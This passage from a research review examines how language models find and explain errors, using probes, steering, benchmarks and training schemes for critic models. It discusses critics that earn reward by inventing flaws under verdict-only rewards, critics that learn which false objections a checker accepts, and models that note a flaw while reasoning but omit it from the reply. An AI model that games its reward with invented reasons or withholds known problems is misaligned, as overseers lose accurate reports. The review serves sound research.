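The effect on recovery was larger. After planted errors in GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77 to nearly 90 per cent with positive steering and fell to just above 50 with negative steering. Positive steering made much less difference on questions without planted errors. Accuracy rose in seven of the 16 combinations of model and test, fell slightly in two and stayed the same in the rest.

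The vector therefore influences how well these models find and repair errors. But it can't contain their knowledge of any particular flaw, because it is an average over many questions and the researchers added the same vector for every problem. The most likely explanation is that it makes the model recheck more often, much as the word "Wait" did in Tsui's experiments. On the faulty sum, steering made the model redo the addition correctly rather than produce a critique it had already formed but not stated.

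### What correctness probes detect

Several studies besides *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* have trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Many of these predictions don't depend on any particular error, so a successful prediction doesn't by itself show that the model knows what the error is.

*No Answer Needed* (2025) probed a model's activations after it had processed the question but before it had generated any of the answer. The probes could still predict whether the answer would be correct. They couldn't have detected a flaw in an answer that hadn't been written, so they must have used other information, such as the difficulty of the question or the model's familiarity with the subject. A probe that reads a finished answer may rely on the same information.

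Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made this comparison with a small model that runs its layers four times for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe reading the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer, predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, where 0.5 is chance. The model's confidence in its own wording gave only 0.515. But on another 1,164 questions, that confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe.

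When Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74 per cent of the time. Question difficulty can't explain this result, though with only 73 pairs the margin of error is roughly 10 points either way. The same comparison was inconclusive on GSM8K and on a second version of the model. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens predicted success about as well as the probe, so much of the information was in the visible text. Kirin also found no evidence that the probed model used the information, and steering along the probes' directions did not improve its answers.

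In an earlier version of the experiment, Kirin gave the probe all the text before the line with the final answer. In a later check of 1,557 answers, 56 per cent already contained the correct conclusion in that text, so the probe could have been checking a stated conclusion instead of predicting one.

If a probe detected a particular error, it should be able to say where the error is. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on hard mathematics problems with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They cut each trace off at many points and had the model continue from each point, usually 8 or 16 times. The share of continuations that reached the right answer estimates the value *V* of the trace up to that point. They defined the best value still within reach at step *t*, and the step at which the trace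 is lost, as

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \geq t} V_{t'}, \qquad t_{\text{lost}} = \min\{t : V^*_t \leq 0.1\}$$

This sorts wrong traces into three kinds. If the value is at most 0.1 from the beginning, the problem is too hard for the model. If the value never settles at or below 0.1, another attempt might well have succeeded. Otherwise, the trace was recoverable until a particular step, such as a sign error made after choosing a sound method.

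A probe trained on activations to predict whether the final answer was right reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model went back over its work, did almost as well, reaching 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe also did badly on traces spoiled by one identifiable step. In the larger model, it rated 81 per cent of these as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47 per cent of traces where another attempt might have succeeded. A second probe, trained differently on activations from the same layers, reversed that order, so the pattern depends on the training method.

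No individual probe located the spoiling step better than a rule that picked a late step based only on the length of the trace. In the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the step did no better than this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes gave better results than the rule in one of two versions. In the larger model, Subhnil and colleagues tested only one kind of probe, and it did worse than the rule each time.

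The test was hard because whether a step spoils a trace depends partly on what the model would write afterwards, which the probe has no access to, and because the spoiling step need not be the first false statement. The probe did show a faint sign of local information. Its estimate of success was lower at the spoiling step than elsewhere in the trace, and in the larger model it was lower even than at steps in a similar position. Still, the probe detected failure with an AUROC of 0.81 but had no useful ability to locate it, so its signal looks more like a general indication of failure than an unstated critique of a particular step.

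*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to finding specific content. In one of its tasks, the model had to choose the right value from about 50 candidates. A linear probe was trained to identify the right value from the last layer's activations, using only cases in which the model had chosen a wrong one. The probe succeeded in 73.9 per cent of cases, 37 times the chance rate.

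The model's activations contained the correct value, which a supervisor would need to fix the answer, even though the model gave a different answer. To know that its answer was wrong, the model would also have to compare the two and detect that they conflict. The probe found only the correct value, which is one part of a critique, and the task was much simpler than judging a proof or a summary.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

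A model may also correctly judge an answer to be flawed but give a reason unrelated to the actual flaw. On the physics problems of Yeadon and colleagues, the models named the wrong step in more than half of the cases where they correctly rejected an answer. A person who checks the named step, finds it sound and dismisses the model's verdict will accept a flawed answer.

Tests that score only verdicts can't show whether a judge identified the flaw. RewardBench, for example, gives a judge full credit for the right preference, whatever led to it. If the better response is the longer one in 65 per cent of pairs, a judge that always prefers the longer response scores 65 per cent without assessing anything else. Even if it writes a plausible critique of the shorter response each time, its mistaken reasons don't affect its score. Training that rewards only verdicts doesn't penalise mistaken reasons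 either.

One remedy is to score the reason separately. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 14 models that accept images and text, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 3,146 requests contained a flaw, such as a question about skull anatomy paired with a geometric diagram. As in RPCBench, the flaws are in the user's input, not in an answer, and nobody asks the model to look for them.

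A panel of three models graded each reply in stages. They first decided whether it said explicitly that something was wrong with the request. A reply that quietly worked around the problem counted as a miss. Only if the model had objected did they score its diagnosis, giving 2 points for identifying the real cause, 1 for a relevant explanation that missed it, and 0 for an irrelevant one. They also scored the remedy from 0 to 2, giving full marks for a useful correction, request for clarification or refusal. The overall quality score combines the detection rate with the average scores for diagnosis and remedy:

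$$\text{quality} = \text{detection} \times \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{diagnosis}}{2} + \frac{\text{remedy}}{2}\right)$$

The largest Qwen3-VL model objected to 60 per cent of the requests and averaged 1.47 for diagnosis and 1.69 for remedy. Its quality score is 0.60 × (0.735 + 0.845) / 2, or about 47 per cent, the highest of the 14 models. Across all the models, the average detection rate was 33.2 per cent and the average diagnosis score was 1.45.

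An average of 1.45 gives only a range for how often the reason was wrong. If no diagnosis was irrelevant, the judges must have given full marks 45 per cent of the time and one point otherwise. If every imperfect diagnosis was irrelevant, they must have given full marks 72.5 per cent of the time. So in between about 27 and 55 per cent of their ratings, the judges found that a model had objected correctly without identifying the real cause. These limits are approximate because the judges' diagnosis scores matched those of human annotators 75 per cent of the time in a smaller sample.

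Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is getting models to object at all, because detection varied much more between models than diagnosis did. GPT-5.1 had the best diagnosis score, 1.79, but objected to only 31.7 per cent of requests. But scoring diagnosis only after detection may exaggerate this contrast. A model that also objects to subtle flaws has harder cases to explain than one that objects only to obvious flaws, which may lower its average. The diagnosis scores therefore don't show which model would explain the same flaws best. The requests were also all flawed, so a model that objected to every request would have a perfect detection rate.

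For five of the models, the researchers also compared the reply with the reasoning that preceded it. On average, the models pointed out the flaw in 47 per cent of cases while reasoning, but in only 28 per cent when replying. Of the flaws that a model identified while reasoning, an average of 46 per cent were missing from its reply, ranging from 28 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68 per cent for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. When a model mentioned the flaw both times, its diagnosis was slightly worse in the reply, by 0.20 points out of 2.

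This is more direct evidence of unstated knowledge than any of the probes provide, because the model had written the flaw down but didn't tell the user. Li and colleagues attribute the omission to a preference for complying with the request, but they didn't test that explanation. In some cases the model may have identified the problem, made a reasonable assumption and treated the problem as not worth mentioning.

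## How the gaps change with model size and longer reasoning

The 2022 experiment found no sign that the gap between verdicts and critiques narrows in more capable models, even though those models wrote better critiques. Both can be true because each model criticised its own answers. As a model improves, its obvious mistakes disappear and the remaining ones are harder to find. Its verdicts improve too, so its critiques can get much better without narrowing the gap.

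Suppose a small model compares pairs of its own answers and picks the better one 75 per cent of the time by verdict and 70 per cent by critique. A larger model scores 90 and 85 on the same pairs, but 80 and 75 on its own answers, which have subtler flaws. The gap between verdict and critique is 5 points in every case. Testing each model only on its own answers shows a gain of 5 points, although the larger model does 15 points better on the same answers.

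Giving every critic the same answers avoids this problem, but as critics get better at judging those answers, both scores approach 100 and the gap has to shrink, even if it would reappear on harder answers. A trend in the gap therefore means little unless we know whether every critic judged the same answers.

### Better critics of better summaries

When Saunders and colleagues had each of their five models criticise its own summaries, labelers rated the larger models' critiques as helpful more often. The larger models' summaries also had fewer flaws to find. Labelers found no flaws in over 30 per cent of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of the weakest models'.

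To separate the two trends, the researchers also had models criticise one another's summaries, and counted only summaries in which a labeler had found a flaw. Larger critics were helpful more often on the same summaries. With the same critic, summaries by larger models were harder to criticise, so their flaws were subtler as well as rarer. Self-critique still improved, because critics improved faster than flaws became harder to find.

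This comparison leaves out flaws that the labelers missed, so the critics got no credit for finding them. If larger models made more of these flaws, that accounts for part of the rise from 15 to 30 per cent.

Saunders and colleagues were cautious about the trend, which was less clear on the artificial tasks. They saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental, and they did not know whether it would hold after both the answering model and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. Their training data also contained more critiques of larger models' summaries, though they thought this mattered little. Even their best model's critiques were helpful much less often than those written by people.

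Larger models were also better at improving their summaries through revision, while the smallest gained little or nothing. Revisions based on a critique beat revisions made without one only when the model wrote several critiques and chose the one it rated most helpful. But when the researchers had the model write eight revisions without a critique and keep the best, the results were at least as good. The larger models' better corrections are therefore weak evidence that their critiques identified what was wrong.

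### Whether judging is easier than solving

Saunders and colleagues gave one reason to expect a model to find its own mistakes: recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. For example, a proposed solution to a 3-SAT puzzle is easy to check clause by clause, but finding one may take a long search. Some proposals for training models depend on this advantage because they reward a model partly based on its judgements of its own reasoning.

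A small pilot study from 2026, *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, tested whether the advantage exists. The researchers fixed the test and the rule for interpreting it in advance. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 51 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, all of which the model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The expected advantage did not appear on any of their criteria, and they cancelled a planned run with a 7-billion-parameter model.

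They then made 17 further measurements on models with up to 72 billion parameters, found almost no discrimination in any of them, and wrongly concluded that this was a general ceiling. The test measured the probability a model assigned to a fixed final answer after sound or corrupted reasoning. A reviewer noticed that the corrupted reasoning still displayed that answer, so a model could give it a high probability regardless of the steps.

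Four corrected tests partly refuted the general claim. The models did respond to the content of the reasoning at every size the researchers could confirm. Models trained to follow instructions were about five times as good at yes-or-no verdicts as models without that training. In every problem, the models' word probabilities also carried a signal at the point where the researchers had corrupted the reasoning, which could help locate an error but not explain it.

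The original negative result still holds, but only for one small model on problems far too hard for it. Checking a step in such a problem may require much of the knowledge needed to solve it. The result doesn't rule out the advantage in larger models or on problems a model can sometimes solve.

### Finding the wrong step in the same solutions

Much of the evidence on size comes from tests in which every critic reads the same answers. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, which range from grade-school exercises in GSM8K to olympiad-level questions in Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each.

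The table shows scores for error location, each the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. For the open models, the first three columns of scores use the most common of eight judgements. The last column gives the average for a single judgement, which for the open models is calculated from their scores on the four sets of problems. All scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini use a single judgement.

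| Model | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average, eight judgements | Average, one judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 36.5 | 27.4 | 32.6 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 69.3 | 41.3 | 52.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 65.6 | 38.3 | 49.3 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 58.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 53.5 | – | 61.9 |
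| o1-mini (reasoning) | 93.2 | 82.4 | – | 87.9 |

Larger models were generally better at locating errors, although the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 32-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K, two small models failed in opposite ways. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters accepted only 6 per cent of the correct solutions, while Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion accepted all of them but located the error in only 16 per cent of the flawed ones. In one case, training made a larger difference than size. The researchers trained a version of the same Qwen2.5-Math model on steps labelled by people, and it scored 56.5 on average, compared with 19.9 for the ordinary version.

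Longer reasoning also helped, but the gain depended on how many judgements the models made per solution. QwQ beat the ordinary Qwen model of the same size by 22 points with eight judgements but by only 4 points with one, and with one it did slightly worse on the two hardest sets. For those single judgements, the researchers had the open models always choose the most probable next word, which may work poorly for long reasoning. They sampled o1-mini's single judgement instead, and it beat every other model by a wide margin.

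All the models in the table scored lower on harder problems. A right final answer was also less reliable evidence of sound reasoning on these problems. Among solutions with a right answer, 3.5 per cent contained a wrong step on GSM8K, compared with 51.8 per cent on Omni-MATH. None of the models that wrote the solutions stood out as especially prone to such errors, so problem difficulty seems to matter more than the choice of model.

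The test leaves out some of the hardest cases. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions, mostly because they couldn't get three experts, out of up to five, to agree on the first error. High scores on the rest don't show that a critic can find errors that experts disagree about.

The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes three other tests that extend the same idea. MR-GSM8K tests whether models can find the first error in solutions to grade-school problems. MR-Ben covers seven fields, including medicine and computer code. PRMBench labels each step by type of error.

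### Known errors in competition and research proofs

Newer models can find most errors in competition proofs, but they still miss many in research mathematics. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written proofs with a label for every step. Across eight runs, the model flagged about 90 per cent of the wrong steps at least once.

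The same model then checked 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed errors in particular lemmas or theorems. After eight runs, it had still missed roughly 40 per cent of the 109 known errors. It also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may be real, since authors don't necessarily know about or disclose every mistake.

The length of a proof appears to be part of the difficulty. Barkallah and colleagues had the model rewrite each proof as short modules, each with premises, a conclusion and the argument between them, and then check every module separately. In one olympiad proof, an early proposition showed that a set could not contain both a number *d* and its negative. A later lemma wrongly treated this as meaning that all the set's nonzero numbers had the same sign. The model detected this error when the proposition was isolated beside the lemma.

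On the research papers, this method found more of the known errors than reading the whole paper did, and it produced fewer reports that matched no known error. On a subset of 35 papers, it helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 tested, including the largest. The papers and models were the same in both conditions, so the improvement shows that the models could recognise some errors they had missed in the full text.

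The tests on competition proofs and papers score only whether a critic locates an error. A smaller test also required the critic to give the right reason. It used 16 AI-written attempts at research problems, in which expert referees had described 24 distinct errors. GPT-5.5 located and correctly explained 54 per cent of the errors in one direct reading and 66 per cent with the modular method, a difference of about three errors. Repeated direct readings added almost nothing, which suggests that the model missed much the same errors each time.

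### Right verdicts with and without the right reason

A critic that locates 60 per cent of errors may have rejected only 60 per cent of the flawed answers, or all of them. Measuring how often a model detects a flaw without being able to identify it requires detection and identification scores for the same answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides both in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers asked models up to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, whether an answer was flawed and what was wrong with it. Another Claude model judged whether the explanation matched an expert's.

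The study reports verdicts as an F1 score for recognising correct answers, but explanations as a percentage of flawed answers, so one can't simply subtract one from the other. It is possible, however, to work out the smallest gap consistent with the best scores. The F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,p_c}{2\,p_c + p_f + r_c}$$

where *p_c* is the number of correct answers the model passes, *p_f* the number of flawed answers it passes, and *r_c* the number of correct answers it rejects. One set of medical questions had 62 correct answers and 160 flawed ones, and the best F1 was 0.937. If that model passed all 62 correct answers, it must have passed about 8 flawed ones, since 124 / (124 + 8) is about 0.94. If it rejected any correct answers, it must have passed even fewer flawed ones. Either way, it flagged about 95 per cent of the flawed answers or more. But no model identified the expert's error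 in more than 80 per cent of them, so the model with the best verdicts fell at least 14 points short on explanations.

The same calculation for arguments about computer programs gives at least 97 per cent flagged and at most 77 per cent explained. For the other subjects, the published scores do not establish whether there is a gap.

Some of these gaps may come from how the study scored explanations. An answer can be wrong for more than one reason, and a model that points out a real error missing from the reference description may get no credit for it. Human experts given the same tasks matched the reference description in only 34 per cent of medical cases and 60 per cent of programming ones. The models outscored the experts on both sets, so the gap doesn't show that they were worse than people at explaining errors.

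Models with similarly accurate verdicts could still differ in how well they identified errors. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as accurate as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the errors. The hardest test used arguments with the correct verdict on a program but the wrong reasons for it. The best model identified the problem in 40 per cent of these arguments, and the human experts in 26 per cent.

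The more recent *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows the comparison model by model. It tested 11 models on 888 model-written proofs in undergraduate and doctoral mathematics. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. A grading model then compared each critic's report with the experts' analysis. In the table, a rejection counts as having the right reason only if the critic's error location and explanation also matched the experts'. All figures are percentages, and the first and last columns are calculated from the study's results.

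| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Share of those rejections with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 21.6 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 92 |
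| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.9 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 79 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 | 78 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 19.2 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 80 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 77 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 83 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 4.8 | 38.7 | 30.7 | 79 |

Every model rejected more flawed proofs than it could properly explain, by an average of 12.3 points. The difference was largest for GPT-5.5, which also rejected the most flawed proofs. But the share of rejections made for the right reasons was about the same in most models. So whether better detectors have a larger gap depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio.

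Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have almost no gap, but it rejected only 38 per cent of the flawed proofs. If those proofs had the clearest errors, its reasons may have usually been right because it rejected proofs cautiously, not because it explains flaws well.

Over-strictness explains some of the gap in the other models. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort rejected 21 per cent of valid proofs, usually because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. If it raised such objections as often to flawed proofs whose real error it had missed, they would account for about 7 points of its 18-point gap. Under the same assumption, they would account for about 2 of the 3 points for Opus 4.8. The assumption is only rough, since it implies a larger gap for GPT-5.2 than observed. But for most of the models, over-strictness estimated this way leaves several points unexplained.

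The gap does not necessarily reflect knowledge that the models failed to state. Incomplete reasons also counted as failures, and a model may have objected to a real but minor slip while missing the fatal error. The grading model, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with human experts in 96.7 per cent of cases, but it was also one of the models tested. The proofs were also unusually hard to judge, because Kong and colleagues had kept those on which Intern-S2 gave inconsistent verdicts.

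### More effort helps proving more than checking

In the two rows for GPT-5.5, the score for writing undergraduate proofs rose from 53.3 to 64.5 at the higher reasoning setting. The model did not reject more flawed proofs, and the share it rejected for the right reason rose by only 1.5 points. These models already reason at length, so the result does not contradict the large gains from o1-mini or from turning on reasoning in small judges. But it suggests that more reasoning may improve a model's own proofs much faster than its criticism of other proofs.

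Kong and colleagues also compared proving and checking on 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order on both). But they also tended to reject more valid ones, so proving ability was only weakly related to overall checking accuracy (0.21). With only 11 models, these correlations are imprecise. A model that can avoid an error may still fail to detect it. Only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs failed because of structural problems such as an incomplete argument, but 25 of the 112 flawed proofs it wrongly accepted had such problems.

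The 2022 trend came from models judging their own answers. Each of these newer tests gives all critics the same answers, so none repeats the 2022 measurement. They show that current models can still reject an answer without identifying its error, but they don't show whether the CD gap has changed since 2022.

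## Whether training can close the gap without rewarding invented flaws

If larger models and longer reasoning do not remove the gap, developers can try training critics to close it. Most recent attempts use reinforcement learning, and the results depend heavily on what is rewarded. Verdicts are easier to check than explanations, but a reward based only on the verdict gives full credit to a correct verdict supported by an invented flaw.

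### What a verdict-only reward pays for

Suppose a critic passes or rejects proofs, earning 1 if its verdict matches an expert's and 0 if not. One proof is flawed because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A critique that rejects the proof and names this step earns 1, but so does one that rejects it for omitting a case the proof covers. If someone also checks each explanation and an invented flaw forfeits the reward, only the first critique earns 1.

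| Proof | What the critic does | Reward for verdict only | Reward with explanation checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Rejects it and names the real flaw | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed | Rejects it and invents a flaw | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed | Passes it | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | Passes it | 1 | 1 |
| Sound | Rejects it and invents a flaw | 0 | 0 |

If the reward depends only on the verdict, a critic that finds the real flaw scores the same whether it explains that flaw or invents another. A critic that can't find the flaw scores higher by inventing one than by passing the work. Suppose the critic finds nothing wrong with a proof, but the problem is so hard that 80 per cent of such proofs are flawed. Rejecting the proof with an invented flaw earns 0.8 on average, while passing it earns 0.2. With a perfect check on explanations, the invented flaw would earn nothing and passing would still earn 0.2.

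The check also makes the critic pass proofs that are probably flawed, so its verdicts on these proofs fall from 80 per cent correct to 20. The critic could avoid this by rejecting a proof while reporting that it had found no specific flaw, but neither reward in the example allows for that answer.

There is evidence that verdict-only training makes explanations worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the better of two responses and list their reasons. They compared these lists with human reviewers' reasons, which GPT-5 broke down into separate points. Before training, a model's list included 25 per cent of the human points on average. Verdict-only training lowered this to 21 per cent, while training that also rewarded the reasons raised it to 37 per cent. On creative writing, which different reviewers judged, the figures were 24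 per cent before training, 17 per cent after verdict-only training and 25 per cent when the reasons were also rewarded, so most of the gain did not carry over.

The kind of reason the model gave also changed. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 per cent before training to 62 per cent after verdict-only training.

Rewarding reasons alone didn't work either, because the model's verdicts contradicted its reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied the two rewards, so that the model got no reward for a wrong verdict, however good its reasons. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the larger of their two models chose correctly in 82.0 per cent of cases, compared with 75.7 per cent after training that rewarded only verdicts.

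Their reward for reasons doesn't fully prevent invented points, because it depends on how high the human reviewers' points appear in the model's list. If the reviewers gave two points, a model that lists both and then adds an invented one still gets full marks. Putting the invented point between the other two lowers the mark to 0.83.

### The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2

In November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues published a more direct check in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a verifier to judge mathematical proofs without a reference solution. The verifier wrote an analysis of any problems it found, then scored the proof 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Experts had scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale.

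At first, the reward depended on how close the verifier's score *s′* was to the expert's score *s*:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A score of 0.5 for a proof that the expert had marked 0 thus earned 0.5. A second term, $R_{\text{format}}$, was 1 if the response contained both an analysis and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The reward was the product of the two terms.

Shao and colleagues recognised that this reward did not depend on whether the reported problems existed. On a flawed proof, the verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the reasons for it. They therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses on two questions: whether the problems were real, and whether they justified the score. From these grades they trained a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and marks the analysis 0, 0.5 or 1.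 They then continued to train the verifier with this mark as a third factor:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

A correct score now earned no reward if the analysis supporting it was marked 0. On proofs set aside for validation, the average mark for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Its scores stayed as accurate as before, whereas in the invented example better explanations made the verdicts less accurate.

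The rise closed almost three quarters of the distance to a perfect mark. But the meta-verifier that awarded these marks had also supplied the training reward, so the average would also have risen if the verifier had learned to write false analyses that the meta-verifier accepted. Nor does the average measure how often the verifier invented a flaw, because an analysis can get a low mark for other reasons, such as citing a real problem that doesn't justify the score the verifier gave.

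The researchers applied the same idea to self-criticism. When they asked the proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They then based 76 per cent of the reward on the proof and 24 per cent on the self-assessment. A model that wrote a worthless proof and accurately explained what was wrong with it earned 0.24, while one that called the same proof correct earned nothing. After this training, the model usually identified real problems in the proofs it couldn't complete.

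### Who checks the meta-verifier

Experts set the meta-verifier's standard but didn't keep direct control over how it was applied. Shao and colleagues trained the final verifier both to grade proofs and to check the resulting analyses, and in the last two rounds of training they replaced human labels with automatic ones. The verifier wrote several analyses of each new proof. When an analysis reported a problem, the model assessed that analysis several times and kept it only if most assessments confirmed the problem. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score were kept, the proof received that score. If no reported problem was confirmed, the proof counted as fully correct. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

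They argued that this could work because checking a reported problem is easier than finding one. Taking a majority also helps if mistakes are independent. For example, if each assessment were wrong 20 per cent of the time, a majority of five would be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. But if all five share the same misunderstanding, which is a real risk when one model makes them all, the majority is no better than one assessment. And if every analysis misses a flaw, the procedure labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns from that label. The researchers say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no rate of agreement.

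How much an unreliable check weakens training depends on both kinds of mistake. Let ρ⁺ be the share of invented flaws that the check accepts and ρ⁻ the share of real flaws that it rejects. A true explanation then earns the reward with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and an invented one with probability ρ⁺, so the average advantage of the true one is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable checks in reinforcement learning, describes how a checker's errors shrink the training signal. The fraction that remains is the rate at which the checker accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. If a meta-verifier accepts 90 per cent of real flaws and 20 per cent of invented ones, 70 per cent of the signal remains.

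Even then, invention can pay when the critic finds nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the proof is flawed. Inventing a flaw earns *p*ρ⁺ on average and passing the proof earns 1 − *p*, so invention earns more whenever

$$\rho^+ > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the earlier example, where *p* is 0.8, the check must catch at least three quarters of invented flaws to remove the incentive. If 95 per cent of the proofs are flawed, it must catch about 95 per cent of invented flaws. The check therefore has to be most reliable on the hardest problems, where it is probably least reliable. ρ⁺ may also change during training, because the critic can learn which false objections the check accepts. The review cites earlier work in which training eventually over-optimised a learned substitute for the true goal.

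Giving the checker an expert's analysis makes its task easier. Kong and colleagues did this when they trained a verifier for advanced proofs, using about 2,000 expert annotations. Their checking model only had to decide whether an objection matched what the expert had written, not whether it was mathematically right. Most of the difficult proofs they had selected were flawed, and they were concerned that the verifier would learn to reject too much. So they had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, which added about 1,200 correct ones. The finished system accepted a proof only if it did so on all eight readings, and it scored well above GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs. But that score covers only the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether rewarding explanations improved them.

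Repeated votes by a model can also replace experts in labelling individual steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a model check each step of a solution 16 times and used the majority judgement as the label. These labels matched the researchers' own judgements on 89 per cent of steps, compared with 76 per cent for a single check. A verifier trained on them scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, slightly better than one trained on labels from a model that was given the correct answers (66.4). Access to the answers had led that model to accept flawed steps when the final answer was right.

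However, the votes covered only the judgements. Each training example used the written reasons from one check that agreed with the majority on every step, and the procedure did not test whether those reasons were true. A verifier trained to write reasons as well as judgements scored 65.7, slightly below the one trained on judgements alone. But models that learned mathematics with its verdicts as rewards did better, averaging 47.4 per cent on six tests, compared with 44.1 per cent for those that used the judgement-only verifier.

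### Rewarding critiques by the corrections they produce

A researcher can measure an explanation's effect instead of checking the explanation itself. One model answers a question, the critic comments on the answer, and the first model tries again. If the second answer is right, the critic earns a reward. This requires only an answer key, and a useless critique should earn less than a useful one.

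Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Critique-RL* that rewarding a critic only for its effect on the second answer does not make it a good judge. They tried three versions of this reward on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B. Two of them, which rewarded a right second answer or an improvement over the first, made the critic too cautious. It protected right answers but did little to correct wrong ones. The third gave most of its reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one. It produced more corrections, but the critic did too little to protect right answers. In each case, the critic became better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

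This is likely because the reward depends on what the answering model does with the critique. The critic gets a reward for a false objection if the model ignores it and keeps its right answer, but gets no reward for correctly rejecting an answer that the model can't repair.

The researchers' remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only when its verdict on the original answer is correct. In the second, it also earns one when the corrected answer is right, while a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model help to preserve its judgement:

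$$R = R_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{verdict}} - \text{penalty}$$

They compared this with four other ways of training a critic. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates example critiques. STaR repeatedly fine-tunes the critic on its own critiques that led to right answers. Retroformer and CTRL use reinforcement learning with rewards based on the corrected answer. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of mathematics questions. "Answers" is the percentage of final answers that were right, and "verdicts" is the percentage of original answers that the critic judged correctly.

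| Critic | MATH: answers | MATH: verdicts | GSM8K: answers | GSM8K: verdicts | AQuA: answers | AQuA: verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – | 63.4 | – |
| SFT | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| STaR | 54.1 | 69.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Retroformer | 52.3 | 68.0 | 80.8 | 77.1 | 63.4 | 70.6 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| Two-stage training | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 65.8 | 78.1 |

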